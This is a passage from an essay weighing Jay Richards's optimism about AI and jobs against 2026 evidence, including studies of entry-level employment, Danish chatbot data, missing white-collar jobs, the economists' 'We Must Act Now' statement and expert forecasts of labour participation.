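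City streets are much harder, and the evidence is mixed. Fortune (November 2026) reports that Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. It also reports that California barred the cars from freeways on November 11, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A car can be safer than a person on average and still mishandle a situation that almost any driver would understand. This supports Richards's remark that the last part of driving is the hardest to automate, but it does not help drivers whose passengers now take driverless cars on ordinary streets.

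Moravec's paradox describes the order in which machines have acquired abilities so far. It is a reason to expect plumbers to keep their jobs longer than bookkeepers, but not forever.

The paradox also fits awkwardly with Richards's argument from creative freedom. He says people will flourish in an information economy, yet the paradox implies that work with information is easier to automate than physical work. He can reconcile the two by saying that only routine mental work is at risk. In a passage that Mind Matters quotes, he expects the lasting jobs to involve creativity, "complex modeling, know-how, and movement". But a great many office workers are neither especially original nor good with their hands. If they all retrain for physical work, they may well find it, as Richards predicts, but the extra competition would tend to lower wages there.

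### Work that people want from people

Richards expects interpersonal skills to become more valuable. He argues that as technology connects more people, someone has to get them to work together, and that machines will not do that any time soon. He therefore forecast that coders would be replaced sooner than people with "soft skills".

His main example of soft skills, managing people, is less reassuring. A manager who is good with people is valuable to a company that employs a lot of them, but if machines write the code, there are fewer programmers to manage. Nurses and teachers are in a stronger position because they work with patients and pupils, who will still be there.

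Some customers will also pay for a person's work even when a machine does the job just as well. Richards says he might value hand-made shoes even if he could get machine-made ones. He seems to have raised this against Harari too, since the notes to the first podcast list "bespoke labor" right after "a new useless class".

Harari answered a version of this argument at Davos. The moderator, the neuroscientist Irene Tracey, said that people would care less about a robot outrunning Usain Bolt than about Bolt himself, and that she would value a book by Harari more than one by an AI. Harari asked her which financial adviser she would follow, a woman with a life story she could empathise with or an AI that had no story or emotions but gave better advice.

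Both examples are convincing because customers want different things in each. People watch a race to see what human runners can do, so a faster robot is no substitute. People hire a financial adviser to make money, and most would switch to whichever adviser made them more. Much work falls between the two. A patient wants the right diagnosis and may also want a person to deliver it, but a hospital can meet both wishes with fewer doctors than it has now.

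Richards does not estimate how many jobs this preference could support. The answer depends partly on what share of their income people spend on such work, as an invented example shows. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods and services and pays $60 of that to workers. Machines then raise output to $500 and take over everything except the work that customers want a person to do. If people spend a tenth of all income on that work, and all of it goes to the workers, they receive $50, enough to employ the whole workforce at about five-sixths of its old pay. If people spend only a fiftieth, workers share $10, and few could live on it unless machines had made most things very cheap.

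So a modest taste for human service could support many jobs if machines make the economy much richer. But in the first case $450 of the $500 goes to the owners of the machines, so they have most of the money that customers can spend. According to Hanson, Ford concedes that the economy might adapt in roughly this way, with new industries that cater only to a very wealthy elite. Ford calls this "the most frightening scenario of all", though Richards could still be right that people would have jobs.

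## What economists of automation find and expect in 2026

American unemployment fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among people over 25 with at least a bachelor's degree, the rate was 2.4 percent.

The unemployment rate can miss permanent technological unemployment, however, because it leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work. Economists therefore also watch the participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It fell from 62.5 to 61.8 percent over the same year, while the number of people with jobs fell by about 120,000. So unemployment went down because fewer people were looking for work.

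An ageing population lowers participation with or without AI. In November about 5.5 million people outside the labour force said they wanted a job, which is 2 percent of everyone aged 16 and over. If machines had already made a large class of people unemployable, that number should be much bigger. But hiring is weak. Employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year.

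### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of trouble is among people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure", roughly how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or greatly speed up, and tracks employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

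Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Had the exposed jobs kept pace, they would stand at 110 percent of their old level instead of 89 percent, so the shortfall is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19 percent

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13 percent, but it used a different method that adjusted for changes at each firm. The gap was already 15 percent in July 2025 by the newer method, so it has grown by about four points since then.

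Workers over 25 show no gap of this size. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a steep fall among them has little effect on the total.

How people use AI also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records of requests to Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations in which AI mostly does the task from those in which it mostly helps a person do it. Young people's employment fell where AI mostly does the task, while employment was flat or rising where it mostly helps, especially for experienced workers. AI is apparently substituting for some workers while complementing others. One possible reason is that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge that comes from practice. This would favor experienced workers, but beginners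 need jobs to gain that experience.

*Canaries* finds little effect on base pay, but new graduates seem to have lost income by ending up in different jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that the graduates most exposed to AI at first had employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. This is disruption in Richards's sense, since many of them found other work, though it paid less than they might have expected.

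### The Danish comparison

If AI is behind the fall in entry-level jobs, the firms that use it should be the ones hiring fewer beginners. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, checked this in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, from software developers to teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared changes in pay and hours for chatbot users with those for similar people who did not use chatbots.

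The estimates were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent up to December 2024. The study's earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found that chatbots saved their users only about 3 percent of their time, which partly explains the near-zero estimates.

Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the American gap. It isn't decisive, because a comparison between firms would miss some effects of AI. An employer may stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, or because it is losing customers to a rival that already uses AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise both kinds of problem. The Danish records also end before AI agents became much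 better at office work.

The study does partly support Richards, who would expect people to take on new work. At workplaces that actively promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced or fitting it into the office's routines.

### The missing white-collar jobs

A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimates that the United States would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019 (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The actual number is about 31.9 million, roughly 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

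The researchers say the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. This would explain how it can exist alongside low unemployment among graduates, since some of the people who would have been hired are presumably working elsewhere.

The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing at its old pace. April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT came out, and few companies could have reorganised their offices around it by then. Something else probably started the decline, though AI may have prolonged it since.

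### Why the cause is disputed

Irwin and Brown relay two other explanations from the report: higher interest rates, and companies undoing their pandemic hiring spree. Both would hurt beginners most. When borrowing is expensive, a firm can put off expanding without dismissing anyone, which leaves few openings for newcomers.

*Canaries* tests the interest-rate explanation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations trailed growth in the least exposed fifth by 18 percentage points. The gap barely changes after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it has kept widening long after rates peaked. But rates can still hold down employment after they peak, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links that month's poor figures to still-elevated rates and inflation.

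Education makes much more difference. When the economists adjust for the share of workers in each occupation with a college degree, the gap halves to 9 points. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This could mean that demand for young graduates has weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be best at the work graduates do, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure.

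They add that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. They do not claim that AI caused the gap.

Tariffs are a less likely cause of the shortage of openings for junior programmers and customer-service staff, because they raise costs mainly for firms that buy and sell goods.

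Economists do not agree on which jobs are exposed to AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure, some based on what AI could do and others on what people use it for. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *We are driving in the fog* that the measures differed most for the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. The gap reported in *Canaries* appears under several of the alternative measures, so this disagreement weakens its finding less than it might seem to.

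Evidence from job advertisements is also mixed. A working paper by Jon Hartley and coauthors, summarised in the Hoover Institution's *Why Nations Win or Lose the Technological Race* (2026), found no statistically significant fall in postings as AI spread. Yet the American workers it surveyed put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20 percent on average. The Burning Glass report found that in industries that use AI heavily, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average. The two findings on postings are compatible because employers can advertise as many jobs as before while asking for more experience.

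AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

### The July 2026 statement

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a statement called *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it.

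The statement is four sentences long, by Newsday's count. It says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The change "could bring risks, including large-scale job displacement", as well as big gains in living standards. The statement calls for economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the problem and steer AI towards complementing people.

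The signers call mass displacement a risk but do not forecast it. They give no number of jobs and no date, and do not say whether displaced workers would find other work. This cautious wording is presumably one reason so many people with different views could sign. The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz signed but told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that he found the statement too weak because it gives governments no principle to follow.

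Acemoglu, co-author of the task model, signed as well. Guggenheim's newsletter says he considers 10 percent job displacement within a decade likely, but it quotes him as saying that 10 percent of tasks or jobs "can be done by AI within a 10-year horizon, definitely". Many readers of Frey and Osborne's 47 percent figure also mistook "can" for "will". Acemoglu thinks the disruption would be "huge", and he says the acceleration of AI around the start of 2026 surprised him. He still calls it unrealistic to expect AI to do 40 or 50 percent of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, a claim he attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

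### What economists forecast

In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Half expected no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net growth, according to a summary by the newsletter Platformer, reprinted in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The sample is too small to represent the profession, and "no net change" could describe anything from little disruption to millions of people changing jobs.

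*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more detailed survey, run between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and only around 3 percent of the experts contacted finished it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the answers to correct for experience and region.

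Everyone considered three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do it now:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
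- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 percent probability, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent. Participation stood at 62.6 percent in January 2025, and their median forecasts for it were as follows.

| Economists' forecast | Start of 2030 | Start of 2050 |
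|---|---|---|
| All things considered | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| If progress is slow | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| If progress is rapid | 59.3% | 55.0% |

The economists expect rapid progress to lower participation by 4.2 percentage points by 2050, compared with slow progress. In today's population of about 270 million people aged 16 and over, that is 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. Hardly any of this would show up as unemployment. The economists expect about 6 percent of the labour force to be unemployed in 2050 under rapid progress, against 5 percent in their overall forecast. The rest would have stopped looking for work. Some of them might be able to afford to retire early in a richer country, so 10 million is not a count of people who want work and cannot get it.

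The medians also don't show how uncertain the economists are. If progress is rapid, their pooled forecasts imply about a one-in-seven chance that participation will be below 45 percent by 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce. They give rapid progress a 14 percent chance, so the combined probability is very roughly 2 percent, a small chance of something Richards says will not happen.

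The experts' disagreement about 2050 comes more from differing views of what very capable AI would do to the economy than from differing views of how quickly AI will improve. Richards's dispute with the pessimists is also about the economic effects, since he is willing to assume that the technology will work. But the survey closed in February 2026, and some participants may since have changed their minds about how quickly AI will improve.

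The forecasts by type of work fit Richards's expectations only partly. Under rapid progress, care and service jobs are forecast to grow from 46 to 57 percent of the labour force by 2050, as his emphasis on interpersonal skills would suggest. White-collar work keeps its share of about a fifth. Skilled trades and industrial work shrink from 13 to 8 percent, although he expects know-how and movement to protect jobs.

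### The optimists

Mario Loyola, a colleague of Richards at Heritage, makes the optimistic case with more recent evidence than Richards uses. In *What AI Means for the Future of Work* (2025), he argues that technology makes workers more productive, which raises investment and wages, then demand, and finally employment. He cites the economists Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis, who found that wages and employment both rose in occupations highly exposed to AI. He also cites a study of Swedish firms that received grants to adopt AI, which found that these firms advertised more jobs, especially white-collar ones, and did not reduce employment over five years.

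The Johnston and Makridis result is compatible with *Canaries*, since an occupation can grow while hiring fewer beginners. The Swedish study is less informative about current AI, because a five-year record available in 2025 must begin before ChatGPT's release.

Loyola also makes a philosophical argument much like Richards's. He writes that work "properly understood as intentional creation" is different from a task and that no one can automate it. By that definition, a machine could take over every task in an office and put the staff out of their jobs without automating any work.

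In McKinsey's *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the United States could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers in declining occupations may have to move to new ones. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require some kind of credential.

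### Where Richards agrees with them and where he does not

Richards does not seem to have debated any of these economists directly, and Loyola's article does not mention him, but his position is easy to compare with theirs.

There is little to dispute about the lump-of-labor fallacy. Karger's economists are not committing it, since they expect faster growth along with lower participation. The *Journal*'s economists who foresee no net change may well expect, as Richards does, that new jobs will replace the old. Acemoglu and McKinsey share his view that disruption will be serious, and Korinek shares his worry about its speed. Korinek says in the Stanford announcement that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

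Most of the economists in Karger's survey also don't support a universal basic income. About 37 percent support one, while 72 percent support retraining. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, puts full employment ahead of cash payments. He would use the gains from AI to pay for new jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Richards would probably dislike this remedy because he looks mostly to individuals and entrepreneurs.

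Richards rules out a permanent fall in demand for human labour on the grounds that machines are not agents. But many economists now treat the possibility as an open question, as the task model allows.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues come closest to Richards's premise when they attribute steady employment after earlier waves of technology to "the generality of human capability". But people would lose that advantage if machines became general enough, whereas Richards believes that what sets people apart is permanent.
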